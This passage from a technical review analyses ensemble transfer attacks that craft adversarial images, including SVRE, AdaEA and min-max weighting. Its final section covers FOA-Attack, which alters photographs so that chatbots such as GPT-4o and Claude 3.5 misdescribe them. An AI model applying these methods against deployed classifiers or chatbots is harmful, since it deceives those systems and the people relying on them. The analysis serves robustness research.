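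3. Pick a surrogate $k$ at random and compute the corrected gradient $\tilde g_m = \nabla J_k(\tilde x_m) - \big(\nabla J_k(x_t) - g^{\text{ens}}\big)$.
4. Update the inner total, $\tilde G_{m+1} = \mu_2 \tilde G_m + \tilde g_m$, and move the working copy, $\tilde x_{m+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\{\tilde x_m + \beta\,\mathrm{sign}(\tilde G_{m+1})\}$. Go back to step 3 until the copy has made $M$ moves.
5. Discard the working copy. Add the inner total to the outer one, $G_{t+1} = \mu_1 G_t + \tilde G_M$, and move the real image, $x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(G_{t+1})\}$.

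Xiong and colleagues set both decay factors, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, to 1 and both step sizes, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to 1.6 on the 0-to-255 scale. They set $M$ to four times the number of surrogates, so with four surrogates there are 16 inner steps.

The inner loop begins with a step of plain averaging. At $m = 0$ the working copy is still at $x_t$, so the chosen surrogate's two gradients cancel and $\tilde g_0 = g^{\text{ens}}$ for any choice of surrogate. With $M = 1$, SVRE would therefore be plain averaging.

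SVRE differs most from SVRG in its last step. In SVRG, the parameters reached in the inner loop become the next snapshot, so the inner steps themselves train the model. SVRE returns to where the inner loop started and keeps only the sum of the gradients it collected, which it uses to update the real image. The inner loop may have changed a pixel value in the copy by 16 units, but this update changes it in the real image by only 1.6.

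The published pseudocode also has two oddities. Unlike MI-FGSM, it doesn't rescale gradients before adding them to the running total. It also divides the ensemble's gradient by $K$, although the ensemble's loss is already an average. Taken literally, this extra division would shrink the stored average to a quarter of its proper size with four surrogates, so it is probably a mistake in the notation.

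### A worked example

In an example with one pixel value and two surrogates, the gradients at $x_t$ are 3 and −1, so the stored average is 1. The surrogates' gradients deviate from this average by 2 and −2. Later in the inner loop, SVRE subtracts each surrogate's deviation from any new gradient it computes for that surrogate.

| Position of the working copy | Gradients of the two surrogates | True mean | Variance without correction | Corrected estimates | Variance with correction |
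|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At $x_t$ | 3 and −1 | 1 | 4 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Nearby | 3.2 and −0.9 | 1.15 | 4.2 | 1.2 and 1.1 | 0.0025 |
| Far away | −2 and 2 | 0 | 4 | −4 and 4 | 16 |

Near the point where the full ensemble gradient was last computed, the correction brings the estimate close to the true mean of 1.15, whichever model is picked. Without it, a randomly picked model would give 3.2 or −0.9, so the sign of the gradient would depend on chance.

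Far from the snapshot, the surrogates' gradients have switched sides of the mean. The first surrogate's gradient is now 2 below the mean, but SVRE still subtracts 2 because that gradient was 2 above the mean at the snapshot. The estimate is therefore −4, twice as far from the true mean as the uncorrected gradient. The variance is 16, against 4 for picking a surrogate at random. Both rows average to the true mean, so an unbiased estimate can still have higher variance.

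The correction removed the randomness of sampling one surrogate at a time, but even in the good case, the two surrogates' own gradients, 3.2 and −0.9, still conflict.

### Reported results

Xiong and colleagues used the usual 1,000 images and a cap of 16/255, and averaged SVRE's results over five random seeds. They added SVRE and plain averaging of logits to five base attacks: the plain iterative sign attack, MI-FGSM, and three attacks that also alter the image or its gradient. Of these three, TIM smooths the gradient with a small filter, which approximates attacking many slightly shifted copies of the image. TI-DIM adds random resizing and padding, and SI-TI-DIM also adds five copies with scaled pixel values.

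The table gives average success rates in per cent, with plain averaging first and SVRE second.

| Base attack | Four held-out networks | Three adversarially trained networks | Nine other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 62.83 → 79.02 | 22.43 → 34.05 | 29.39 → 40.40 |
| MI-FGSM | 84.13 → 93.59 | 44.03 → 54.21 | 48.78 → 56.03 |
| TIM | 85.98 → 91.33 | 67.10 → 84.40 | 64.16 → 77.36 |
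| TI-DIM | 93.28 → 96.14 | 83.10 → 93.02 | 76.99 → 86.12 |
| SI-TI-DIM | 97.08 → 98.35 | 94.37 → 97.38 | 89.82 → 93.59 |

The SVRE experiments used four ordinarily trained networks. For the held-out column, each network was the target in turn, with images crafted on the other three. For the other columns, all four were surrogates. The adversarially trained targets were trained on images crafted on other models, and the nine other defences include JPEG compression and networks that clean up the image before classifying it.

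SVRE beats plain averaging in every cell, and most of the leads are far too large to be chance. Its largest lead on held-out networks, with the plain iterative attack, is the least convincing because SVRE accumulates gradients in its inner loop, which amounts to momentum, while plain averaging has none. Momentum alone raises plain averaging's success rate from 62.83% to 84.13%, a larger gain than SVRE's. The MI-FGSM row is a better comparison because both methods have momentum, and there SVRE cuts the failure rate on held-out networks from 15.9% to 6.4%.

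With SI-TI-DIM, SVRE leads plain averaging by only 1.27 points on held-out networks. Plain averaging failed on only 2.9% of images in that test, so SVRE removed over 40% of the remaining failures. The small lead is therefore not evidence that SVRE stops working when the base attack is strong, but an attacker who already uses SI-TI-DIM gains little from adding SVRE against ordinary networks.

The averages over the nine defences combine results that vary considerably. With MI-FGSM, the gain was 14.9 points on one of the leading defences from the 2017 contest and 13.2 points on JPEG compression, but only 1.2 points on NRP, a network trained to remove adversarial changes.

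The targets also resembled the surrogates. All four ordinarily trained networks come from the Inception and ResNet families, and the adversarially trained targets are retrained versions of two of those networks. The experiments included no transformers. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) later reran SVRE in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* and found that it sometimes did worse than plain averaging against transformers.

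Xiong and colleagues also varied the number of inner steps, $M$, from 0 to 32 in increments of 4. The success rate rose to a peak near $M = 16$ and then fell. They suggested that too few or too many inner steps let the image overfit the current model. They measured the peak on the three adversarially trained networks that also appear in the main results, so the setting may be slightly overtuned to those targets. The held-out results use other targets, so they are less affected.

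With 16 inner steps and four surrogates, SVRE computes nine times as many gradients as plain averaging for the same number of outer steps. None of the figures in the table are adjusted for this difference.

### Why variance reduction is a doubtful explanation

According to Xiong and colleagues, plain averaging reaches poor local optima because the surrogates' gradients differ, and SVRE avoids this by reducing the variance and steadying the direction of the attack. Wang and colleagues repeat this explanation in their 2026 benchmark. They also list SVRE among attacks that adjust the surrogates' weights, but it doesn't adjust them, since every surrogate keeps the same chance of selection throughout.

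SVRE's correction reduces sampling variance, but plain averaging has none because it computes the mean gradient exactly. SVRE's corrected gradient only estimates that same mean, so a more accurate estimate can't explain why SVRE beats plain averaging.

If the inner step size $\beta$ is zero, the working copy never leaves $x_t$. Every corrected gradient then equals $g^{\text{ens}}$ exactly, with zero variance, and the inner total is $M g^{\text{ens}}$. The factor $M$ does not affect the sign update, so the attack reduces to plain averaging with momentum. Any advantage SVRE has over that baseline must therefore come from moving the working copy away from $x_t$, which also makes the correction less accurate.

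SVRG reduces the need to compute exact average gradients over large datasets, a problem that hardly exists in an ensemble attack. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an exact average takes 50,000 gradient computations, and an estimate that requires far fewer is very useful. With four surrogates, the exact average takes only four, and SVRE already uses two on every inner step. With two surrogates, SVRE's corrected estimate takes as many gradient computations as the exact average.

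The surrogates still disagree under SVRE, because it adds a fixed quantity to each surrogate's gradient without changing the gradients themselves. The spread of the gradients can fall only if the attack happens to reach an image where the surrogates agree more. Tang and colleagues measured a related quantity, the reciprocal of the cosine between each attack's direction and the ensemble's average gradient. For SVRE it rose continuously over the ten iterations. This surprised them, because they took SVRE to be designed to lower it, and they attributed the rise to the cap and the small number of steps. Their measure tracks how far the attack's direction is from the average, not how much the surrogates disagree, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that SVRE succeeds by following the average more accurately.

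**The working copy moves too far.** Sixteen inner steps of 1.6 units add up to 25.6, which exceeds the cap of 16. In the first outer step, a pixel value that moves in the same direction each time reaches the cap after ten inner steps. Long runs in one direction are likely because $g^{\text{ens}}$ enters every corrected gradient and the inner total never decays. Defazio and Bottou point out that consecutive SVRG steps are heavily correlated for the same reason. Many inner gradients therefore come from points far from $x_t$, where the stored deviations are least reliable.

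If the gain came from accurate correction, small inner steps should work best. Xiong and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 25.6, doubling each time, and found that the best value depended on the base attack. They used 1.6 for all the attacks to make the comparison fair.

**With averaged logits, the estimate is biased.** Xiong and colleagues describe the corrected gradient as unbiased, which is true if the ensemble averages losses, but their experiments average logits. The two ways of averaging can give very different gradients. Suppose there are only two labels, and let the margin $z$ be a model's logit for the correct label minus its logit for the other, so that its loss is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$. One surrogate strongly favors the correct label, with $z = 4$, and the other favors neither label, with $z = 0$. Averaging the losses gives the gradients of the two margins weights of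 0.009 and 0.25, so the second surrogate counts 28 times as much. Averaging the logits first gives both a weight of 0.06.

Write $\bar g(x)$ for the mean of the surrogates' own loss gradients and $g^{\text{logit}}(x)$ for the gradient of the loss on averaged logits. On average over random picks, SVRE's corrected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde g_m] = g^{\text{logit}}(x_t) + \bar g(\tilde x_m) - \bar g(x_t).$$

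This equals $g^{\text{logit}}(\tilde x_m)$ only if both kinds of gradient change by the same amount between $x_t$ and $\tilde x_m$. The estimate is exact at the start of the inner loop and can drift as the copy moves away from $x_t$. The bias needn't hurt transfer, but it means the guarantee borrowed from SVRG doesn't apply to the attack that Xiong and colleagues tested. The sign function weakens the guarantee further, because the average of the signs of several estimates generally isn't the sign of their average.

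**Most of the correction cancels.** With $\mu_2 = 1$, the inner total that SVRE passes to the outer step is a simple sum. If $k_m$ is the surrogate picked at inner step $m$, then

$$\tilde G_M = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} \nabla J_{k_m}(\tilde x_m) + \Big(M g^{\text{ens}} - \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} \nabla J_{k_m}(x_t)\Big).$$

The bracket is the correction's entire direct contribution to the real image's step. It is zero when the ensemble averages losses and the inner loop picks every surrogate equally often, so the correction then matters only through its effect on the path of the working copy. When the picks are uneven, the correction compensates for the imbalance. In 16 random draws from four surrogates, for example, each surrogate comes up four times on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. An attacker could avoid this unevenness with much less computation by going through the surrogates in shuffled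 rounds.

### SVRG in network training

SVRG's results in deep learning are another reason for doubt. Defazio and Bottou trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the variance of SVRG's gradients as a fraction of SGD's. They estimated that this ratio must fall below 1/3 to justify the extra computation. For the small network LeNet, it was between 1/4 and 1/2 early in training. For two much larger networks, a 110-layer ResNet and a DenseNet, it was above 1 for most of each pass through the data until they first reduced the learning rate, which means the correction was adding noise. More frequent snapshots could not fix this without too much extra computation.

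The main problem seems to have been how far the parameters moved from the snapshot. The gradients of LeNet and the DenseNet changed at about the same rate per unit of distance, but the DenseNet's parameters moved away from the snapshot much faster. On the larger networks, SVRG trained a little more slowly than SGD, even without counting its extra computation.

Yin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective*, found a partial remedy, which is to multiply the correction by a coefficient. The value that minimises the variance is

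$$\alpha^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

SVRG and SVRE both fix the coefficient at 1. In the worked example, the best value is about 1.03 at the nearby point and −1 at the distant one. At the distant point, SVRE should therefore have added the deviation instead of subtracting it. When Yin and colleagues computed the best coefficient for real models, it stayed near 1 for logistic regression but fell to about 0.4 for a four-layer network.

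They then let the coefficient decline steadily to zero during training. On ImageNet, this lowered the training loss of all six models they tried, while standard SVRG raised it for four of them. Accuracy on new images changed little, by between −0.6 and +0.5 percentage points, and didn't improve for the two largest models.

Whether SVRE's correction adds noise is an open question, because Xiong and colleagues don't report the variance of their corrected gradients. Defazio and Bottou's results may not carry over, since SVRE refreshes its stored average every 16 steps, far more often than they did in their main experiments, and adjusts an image rather than a network's parameters. However, SVRE's gains don't seem to match the purpose of variance reduction, which is to lower the training loss. In an attack, that corresponds to raising the surrogates' loss, but SVRE and plain averaging reached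 a similar average loss on the surrogates. SVRE did better on the hidden targets, which corresponds to better generalisation, a benefit the ImageNet experiments did not reliably find.

### Looking ahead and visiting one surrogate at a time

A simpler explanation is that SVRE looks ahead. The idea was already in use in single-surrogate attacks, where Lin and colleagues had adapted Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a variant of momentum. Wang, Wu and Chen (2022), in *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning*, write the look-ahead point as

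$$x_t^{\text{nes}} = x_t + \alpha \mu\, g_{t-1},$$

where $g_{t-1}$ is the running total of past gradients (the sign of the second term flips when the attack raises a loss or lowers one, depending on convention). The attack computes the next gradient at this point and then applies it from $x_t$. SVRE does something similar on a larger scale. It sends the working copy up to 16 steps ahead, adds up the gradients along the way, and uses the sum to take one step from the starting point.

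If a pixel's gradient is positive at $x_t$ but turns negative a short distance away, plain averaging raises the pixel's value and may have to lower it later, which wastes part of the ten steps. SVRE may already have enough negative gradients in its sum to lower the value from the start. Adding gradients over a stretch of the path also reduces the influence of features of the loss that exist only at one exact image, which are unlikely to be the same in another model.

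This explanation fits the ablation of $M$ reasonably well. With only a few inner steps, the lookahead is short. After about ten, many pixel values may have reached the cap, and further steps mostly collect gradients from the edge of the allowed range. But the peak alone can't distinguish this explanation from the variance one, which could also account for a peak because the stored deviations become less reliable as the copy moves away.

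In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also doubt that variance is what matters, arguing that lower gradient variance does not always improve generalisation. They cite *TRS*, but its support is indirect because it deals with the similarity of different models' gradients, not with the noise from sampling them. In their own theory, they approximate each model's loss by a quadratic function around the optimum nearest to the adversarial image. In this approximation, an image transfers better if the loss is flat around those optima and the image is close to all of them.

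Their attack, CWA, first takes a small step that makes the image less adversarial, which helps find flat regions of the loss, and then uses the surrogates one at a time. They argue that using them in sequence favours images where the surrogates' gradients align. SVRE's inner loop also uses one surrogate at a time, so it may get some of the same benefit with or without the variance-reduction correction.

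Three experiments would help to separate these explanations. The first would use a single surrogate. The correction then vanishes, because $g^{\text{ens}}$ is that surrogate's own gradient and cancels, so if the inner loop still improved transfer, the improvement would have to come from looking ahead. The other two would use several surrogates. One would replace each corrected gradient with the exact mean at the working copy, which removes all sampling variance. The other would keep the random picks but delete the correction. Xiong and colleagues varied the number of inner steps, the inner step size and the number of outer steps, but they did not report any of these experiments.

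Tang and colleagues' SMER attack is the closest thing to the last experiment. It has almost the same inner loop as SVRE, including four inner steps per surrogate, but no stored average and no correction. With MI-FGSM, SMER fooled the three adversarially trained networks 62.1% of the time, against 54.2% for SVRE and 44.0% for plain averaging. With the plain iterative attack, the rates were 49.2%, 34.0% and 22.4%, in the same order.

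SMER also differs from SVRE in that it adjusts the surrogates' weights during the attack, rescales each gradient before adding it to the total, and uses every surrogate equally often. Any of these differences could account for part of its eight-point lead with MI-FGSM. But an attack with SVRE's inner loop can evidently beat plain averaging by a wide margin without the variance correction.

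## Weights recomputed at every step

SVRE gives every surrogate the same chance of selection throughout the attack. Other attacks use all the surrogates at every step and adjust each one's weight. *ViT EnsembleAttack* (2025) lists adjusting weights and reducing discrepancies between surrogates as the two main lines of work since plain averaging. SMER learns its weights during the attack, and *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* combines adjustable weights with a rule for merging gradients.

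Any method that recomputes weights at every step needs a rule for which surrogate should count for more, and the published rules differ. AdaEA, the attack by Chen and colleagues, gives more weight to the surrogate whose gradient is most effective against the others, while min-max weighting gives more to the surrogate that is hardest to fool. Two recent attacks on multimodal chatbots weight their surrogates in opposite ways, although one extends the other, and both papers report a gain.

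### Testing each gradient on the other surrogates

At every step, AdaEA measures how well each surrogate's gradient transfers within the ensemble:

1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each surrogate's own loss at the current image $x$.
2. Make one trial image per surrogate, $x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$.
3. Run every trial image through every surrogate. Write $s_{k,i}$ for surrogate $k$'s loss on the image made with surrogate $i$'s gradient.
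4. Turn these losses into scores $\rho_i$, and the scores into weights $w_i$ with a softmax:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq i}\frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j}} .$$

The denominator $s_{k,k}$ is surrogate $k$'s loss after a step along its own gradient, which is usually the step of that size that raises the loss most. A ratio of 0.6 means a step along another surrogate's gradient gives surrogate $k$ 60% of the loss that its own step would. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights respond to differences in these ratios.

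Here is an example with three surrogates, A, B and C:

| Gradient used for the step | Ratio on A | Ratio on B | Ratio on C | Average on the other two | Weight, $\beta = 10$ | Weight, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | – | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The attack stays close to plain averaging with $\beta = 1$, but is nearly an attack on A alone with $\beta = 10$, the value that Chen and colleagues use. The relative weights depend only on differences between the averages, and at $\beta = 10$ a difference of 0.2 multiplies the relative weight by $e^2$, about 7.4.

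AdaEA multiplies each surrogate's logits by its weight, adds them up, and takes the gradient of the loss on the sum. A surrogate's influence therefore depends on its logits' sensitivity to the pixels as well as its weight. If one surrogate's logits respond twice as strongly as another's, that surrogate has about twice the influence at the same weight.

The score compares total losses rather than increases in loss. Suppose surrogate $k$ starts with a loss of 0.1. Its own gradient would raise this to 1.0, while gradients A and B from two other surrogates would raise it to 0.3 and 0.5. The ratios are 0.3 and 0.5, and if the remaining surrogates give similar ratios, B gets 7.4 times the weight of A. Later in the attack the loss might be 8, and the same three increases would bring it to 8.9, 8.2 and 8.4. The ratios are then 0.92 and 0.94, and B gets only 1.25 times the weight of A. AdaEA's weights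 should therefore become more equal as the attack succeeds, even if some gradients remain much more useful than others.

A more serious worry is that the score measures transfer to the other surrogates, while the attacker cares about transfer to the target. Suppose three of four surrogates are similar convolutional networks, with ratios of 0.8 among themselves, and the fourth is a transformer, with ratios of 0.3 with each of them in both directions. The convolutional networks each average 0.63 and the transformer averages 0.3, so at $\beta = 10$ the transformer gets about 1% of the weight. If the target is also a transformer, AdaEA nearly discards the most relevant surrogate. With two networks of each kind and the same ratios, all four weights would be equal.

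With four surrogates, the trial images also add 16 forward passes per step, and AdaEA needs both the surrogates' separate gradients and the gradient of the weighted sum. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, an AdaEA step takes about three times as much computation as a step of plain averaging. Chen and colleagues ran both methods for 20 steps.

### Freezing pixels on which the surrogates disagree

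AdaEA also has a filter that acts on individual pixels. At each pixel a surrogate's gradient consists of three numbers, one per colour, which form a small vector. The filter computes the cosine between these vectors for different surrogates. If $u_i$ is surrogate $i$'s vector at a given pixel, its average agreement with the others there is

$$d_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\cos(u_i, u_k).$$

The filter sets the ensemble's gradient to zero wherever agreement is −0.3 or lower, so the pixel doesn't change in that step, at least in an attack without momentum. This has some appeal because a sign update ignores the gradient's size. Even when the surrogates' gradients almost cancel, it moves the pixel the full distance in the direction given by the sign of the small remainder.

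Chen and colleagues describe the filter in two incompatible ways. Their text averages $d_i$ over all the surrogates to get one final map, $d$, but their formula compares an individual $d_i$ with the threshold. The difference matters more than it seems to. If each $u_i$ has length 1, the squared length of their sum can't be negative, so

$$0 \le \Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{K} u_i\Big\|^2 = K + K(K-1)\,d, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d \ge -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

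$d$ can fall to −1 with two surrogates but only to −1/3 with four, because four directions can't all oppose one another. A threshold of −0.3 is therefore very close to the minimum for four surrogates. If the vectors pointed in random directions, the filter would zero 35% of pixels with two surrogates, 22% with three and 3.5% with four. The formula's version, which tests one surrogate's average, would zero about 19% with four.

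Real gradients may behave differently, since those for the three colours at a pixel could tend to have the same sign. In the extreme case, each surrogate's gradient either brightens or darkens the pixel as a whole. The averaged map then falls below −0.3 exactly when four surrogates split two against two, which happens 37.5% of the time by chance. The same threshold could therefore filter out very little or quite a lot, depending on how the gradients are distributed.

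Chen and colleagues tuned the threshold and $\beta$ with two surrogates, ResNet-18 and the small transformer ViT-T, and then used the same values with four. The threshold doesn't mean the same thing in both settings. The problem is milder for $\beta$. An average over three ratios usually varies less between surrogates than a single ratio does, so the same $\beta$ usually produces less extreme weights with four surrogates.

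### Larger gains on transformers

The main experiments use two convolutional surrogates, ResNet-18 and Inception v3, and two small transformers, ViT-T and DeiT-T. The targets are four convolutional networks and four transformers. The cap is 8/255, half the usual one, and the base attack is the iterative sign attack without momentum. The table gives average success rates in per cent, and its last two columns give AdaEA's gain in percentage points for each type of target. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

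| Dataset | Plain averaging | AdaEA | Gain on convolutional targets | Gain on transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.56 | 45.09 | 11.3 | 25.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.76 | 71.10 | 3.1 | 11.5 |
| ImageNet | 46.38 | 49.36 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The main gain reported on CIFAR-10 falls to three points on ImageNet, the dataset most of this literature uses. Most of the ImageNet gain comes from transformers. The two largest gains, 6.2 and 6.7 points, are on ViT-B and DeiT-B, which are larger versions of two of the surrogates.

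Perhaps this pattern arises because the convolutional surrogates dominate plain averaging, and AdaEA helps by shifting influence to the transformers. Chen and colleagues found that attacks transfer more easily from transformers to convolutional networks than the other way round, so transformers would tend to receive higher scores. When they raised $\beta$, success on transformers rose and success on convolutional networks fell, which they interpreted as a large $\beta$ putting more emphasis on transformers.

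Their experiments with different mixes of surrogates allow a rough check. The table lists CIFAR-10 success rates, with plain averaging first and AdaEA second.

| Surrogates | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 convolutional | 50.9 → 56.8 | 10.8 → 13.6 |
| 3 convolutional, 1 transformer | 57.3 → 63.8 | 22.5 → 30.6 |
| 2 convolutional, 1 transformer | 26.5 → 31.0 | 12.5 → 18.6 |
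| 2 convolutional, 2 transformers | 31.6 → 42.9 | 24.4 → 51.0 |
| 1 convolutional, 1 transformer | 9.5 → 22.3 | 6.6 → 30.1 |
| 1 convolutional, 2 transformers | 15.4 → 25.6 | 30.2 → 48.0 |
| 1 convolutional, 3 transformers | 43.8 → 49.7 | 54.5 → 72.8 |
| 3 transformers | 36.7 → 36.5 | 69.8 → 72.7 |

AdaEA gains most when the ensemble mixes convolutional networks and transformers without a convolutional majority, and very little when all the surrogates are transformers. When convolutional surrogates outnumber transformers, the gain on transformer targets is only 6 to 8 points, as one would expect if surrogates of the majority type can raise one another's weights.

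Plain averaging over three transformer surrogates fooled ViT-B 38.8% of the time and DeiT-B 71.6%, compared with 31.8% and 59.7% for AdaEA with the balanced set of four surrogates. Dropping the convolutional surrogates also improved plain averaging on all three convolutional targets. The comparison isn't clean, because the three-transformer set includes Swin-T, which the balanced set lacks. Still, given these results, it is hard to separate explanations based on "transferable information" from the simpler possibility that equal weights suited this particular ensemble badly. Chen and colleagues don't report results for a fixed set of weights that favours the transformers, or for rescaling the surrogates' gradients to equal length before averaging, either of which would test this possibility.

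The base attack matters as well. These are the CIFAR-10 results with four base attacks, averaged over a slightly different set of eight targets:

| Base attack | Plain averaging | AdaEA |
|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 12.77 | 36.89 |
| Plain iterative | 28.00 | 46.27 |
| MI-FGSM | 37.07 | 54.81 |
| DI²-FGSM (random resizing and padding) | 72.44 | 80.32 |

Adding random resizing and padding to plain averaging raises its success rate by 44 points over the plain iterative attack and needs no additional gradient computations. AdaEA raises it by 18 points. On top of the resizing, AdaEA adds 8 points and removes more than a quarter of the remaining failures.

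Results against defences are harder to interpret. Across six defences that process the image before classification, AdaEA raised the average success rate from 38.3% to 46.2% with the plain iterative attack. Against one of the six, the compression network ComDefend, every attack in the comparison succeeded between 83.7% and 84.4% of the time, so the defended classifiers probably misclassified most images even without an attack. Against three adversarially trained networks, the success rate rose only from 0.59% to 0.85%, so both methods failed. Chen and colleagues say that the surrogates in this test have totally different architectures from the targets, but Inception v3 is one of the surrogates and two of the three targets are adversarially trained versions of it.

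### Separating the weights from the filter

Chen and colleagues also ran each component of AdaEA without the other, again on CIFAR-10 and with the four default surrogates:

| Method | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 29.96 | 23.94 | 27.29 |
| Weights only | 39.48 | 40.18 | 39.79 |
| Filter only | 38.31 | 47.57 | 42.42 |
| Both | 40.85 | 49.69 | 44.78 |

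The paper reports a total gain of 22.4 points, but its own averages give $44.78 - 27.29 = 17.49$ points. The gains for the separate components, 12.5 and 15.1 points, are correct.

These two gains overlap heavily, so adding the weights to an attack that already has the filter gains only 2.4 points. The weights also account for all the trial images and most of the extra computation. On this evidence, an attacker with limited computing power should use the filter without the weights.

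The filter's 15-point gain is surprising if it freezes only 3.5% of pixels at each step. Either the real gradients oppose each other far more often than random ones, or the experiments used a different version of the filter from the one in the text. It's also unclear why freezing should help so much. If the surrogate gradients split evenly on which way to move a pixel, they give little information about which direction would work against the target, and moving the pixel in a random direction does no harm on average.

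Like the weights, the filter may limit the influence of the convolutional surrogates. Suppose the gradients of the two convolutional networks point toward a brighter pixel, those of the two transformers point toward a darker one, and the convolutional gradients are larger. Plain averaging brightens the pixel, which weakens the attack on a transformer target. The filter cancels that change. This would explain why the filter's gain is 23.6 points on transformers but only 8.4 on convolutional networks, and why adding the weights afterwards changes so little. In the two-surrogate tuning runs, a stricter threshold also improved the attack on transformers and slightly weakened it on convolutional networks.

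### Favouring the surrogate that is hardest to fool

A transformer outnumbered by three convolutional networks would get almost no weight from AdaEA. A rule from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, would give it more weight for as long as it resisted the attack. Let $F_k(\delta)$ be an attack loss that falls as the perturbation $\delta$ brings surrogate $k$ closer to a mistake, so its sign is opposite to that of $J$. The attacker solves

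$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k F_k(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(w_k - \frac1K\Big)^2,$$

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and $\delta$ stays within the cap. The inner maximum picks the weights that make the attacker's position look worst, and the attacker then improves that worst case.

The second sum is a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the weights nearly equal. Without it, the inner maximum would put all the weight on the most resistant surrogate, and the attack would switch from one surrogate to another as each became the most resistant. A very large $\gamma$ gives plain averaging, and $\gamma$ near zero gives the pure worst case.

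For a fixed perturbation, as long as no weight would come out negative, the best weights are

$$w_k = \frac1K + \frac{F_k - \bar F}{\gamma},$$

with $\bar F$ the average attack loss. If four surrogates have losses of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5 and $\gamma = 3$, their weights are about 0.42, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.08.

The algorithm doesn't jump straight to these values. It alternates between one gradient step on the image and one small step on the weights:

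$$w \leftarrow \Pi\Big[w + r\Big(F - \gamma\big(w - \tfrac1K\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Here $F$ is the list of the surrogates' losses, $r$ is a step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest valid set of weights. In the main test with a cap on each pixel value, $r = 1/50$ and $\gamma = 3$, so if the losses stay constant, each step moves the weights about 6% of the remaining distance to their final values. The weights therefore depend on earlier steps, whereas AdaEA computes its weights afresh from the current image. The update needs only the losses, which the attack computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation.

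Wang and colleagues tested it on four classifiers of handwritten digits, using 50 steps and a cap of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the classifiers' remaining accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Images that fool all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.05 | 0.07 | 41.10 | 35.03 | 48.17 |
| Min-max weights | 2.47 | 0.37 | 7.39 | 5.81 | 90.16 |

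With equal weights, the attack keeps optimizing against models A and B long after it has beaten them. Min-max weighting lowers the attack's success rate on those two by about a point and raises it by roughly 30 points on each of C and D. The weight on D rose to 0.45 early in the attack and fell to 0.3 once the attack began to succeed on D. Under three other measures of perturbation size, min-max weighting raised the share of images that fooled all four models by 8 to 26 points.

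This experiment measures success on the surrogates, so it provides no direct evidence about transfer. It also counts an image as a success only if it fools every model, which is what the min-max objective optimises. On ImageNet, that objective may have little room to improve surrogate success. In the 2026 benchmark, plain averaging already fooled its surrogates almost every time but still usually failed against ViT.

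Min-max weighting looks more promising when plain averaging fails to fool one of the surrogates, for instance because that surrogate's gradient is too small to affect the average much. The rule then gives that surrogate more weight. But it would also keep raising the weight of a surrogate that is hard to fool for reasons the target doesn't share, such as adversarial training. Chen and colleagues compared AdaEA only with plain averaging and SVRE, so neither paper compares AdaEA with min-max weighting on hidden targets.

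### Dynamic weights in attacks on multimodal models

Attackers have recently faced a similar choice with multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. The attacker takes two photographs and alters the first until several public vision encoders give both similar features. A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of features. If the attack transfers, a commercial chatbot describes the altered photograph as if it were the second one. A language model judges success by comparing the chatbot's descriptions of the two images.

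Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, introduced FOA-Attack, which uses three versions of CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. Their loss $L_k$ measures how far apart the two images are in encoder $k$'s features, both overall and in clusters of local detail. At step $t$ the weights are

$$S_k = \frac{L_k^{(t)}}{L_k^{(t-1)}}, \qquad w_k = K\,\frac{e^{S_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/\tau}} .$$

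An encoder whose loss falls quickly has a small $S_k$ and gets less weight. Like min-max weighting, the rule favours encoders on which the attack lags behind, but its weights depend on how fast the attack is progressing rather than how far it still has to go. An encoder that the attack has nearly fooled can therefore still gain weight because its loss has stopped falling.

With the chosen temperature $\tau = 1$, the weights can hardly change. FOA-Attack takes 300 small steps, so a loss shouldn't usually change much from one step to the next. Loss ratios of 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00 between consecutive steps give weights of 0.97, 1.01 and 1.02, while plain averaging would set all three weights to 1.

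In the ablation, removing FOA-Attack's dynamic weights lowered success on GPT-4o from 81% to 79% and on Claude 3.5 from 16% to 13%, differences of two and three images out of 100. The weights also can't explain much of FOA-Attack's lead over its predecessor, M-Attack, which scored 73% and 10% on the same images. Some of that lead comes from second attempts, since FOA-Attack tries again with more clusters when the first attempt fails. A single attempt reached 76% on GPT-4o and 12% on Claude 3.5.

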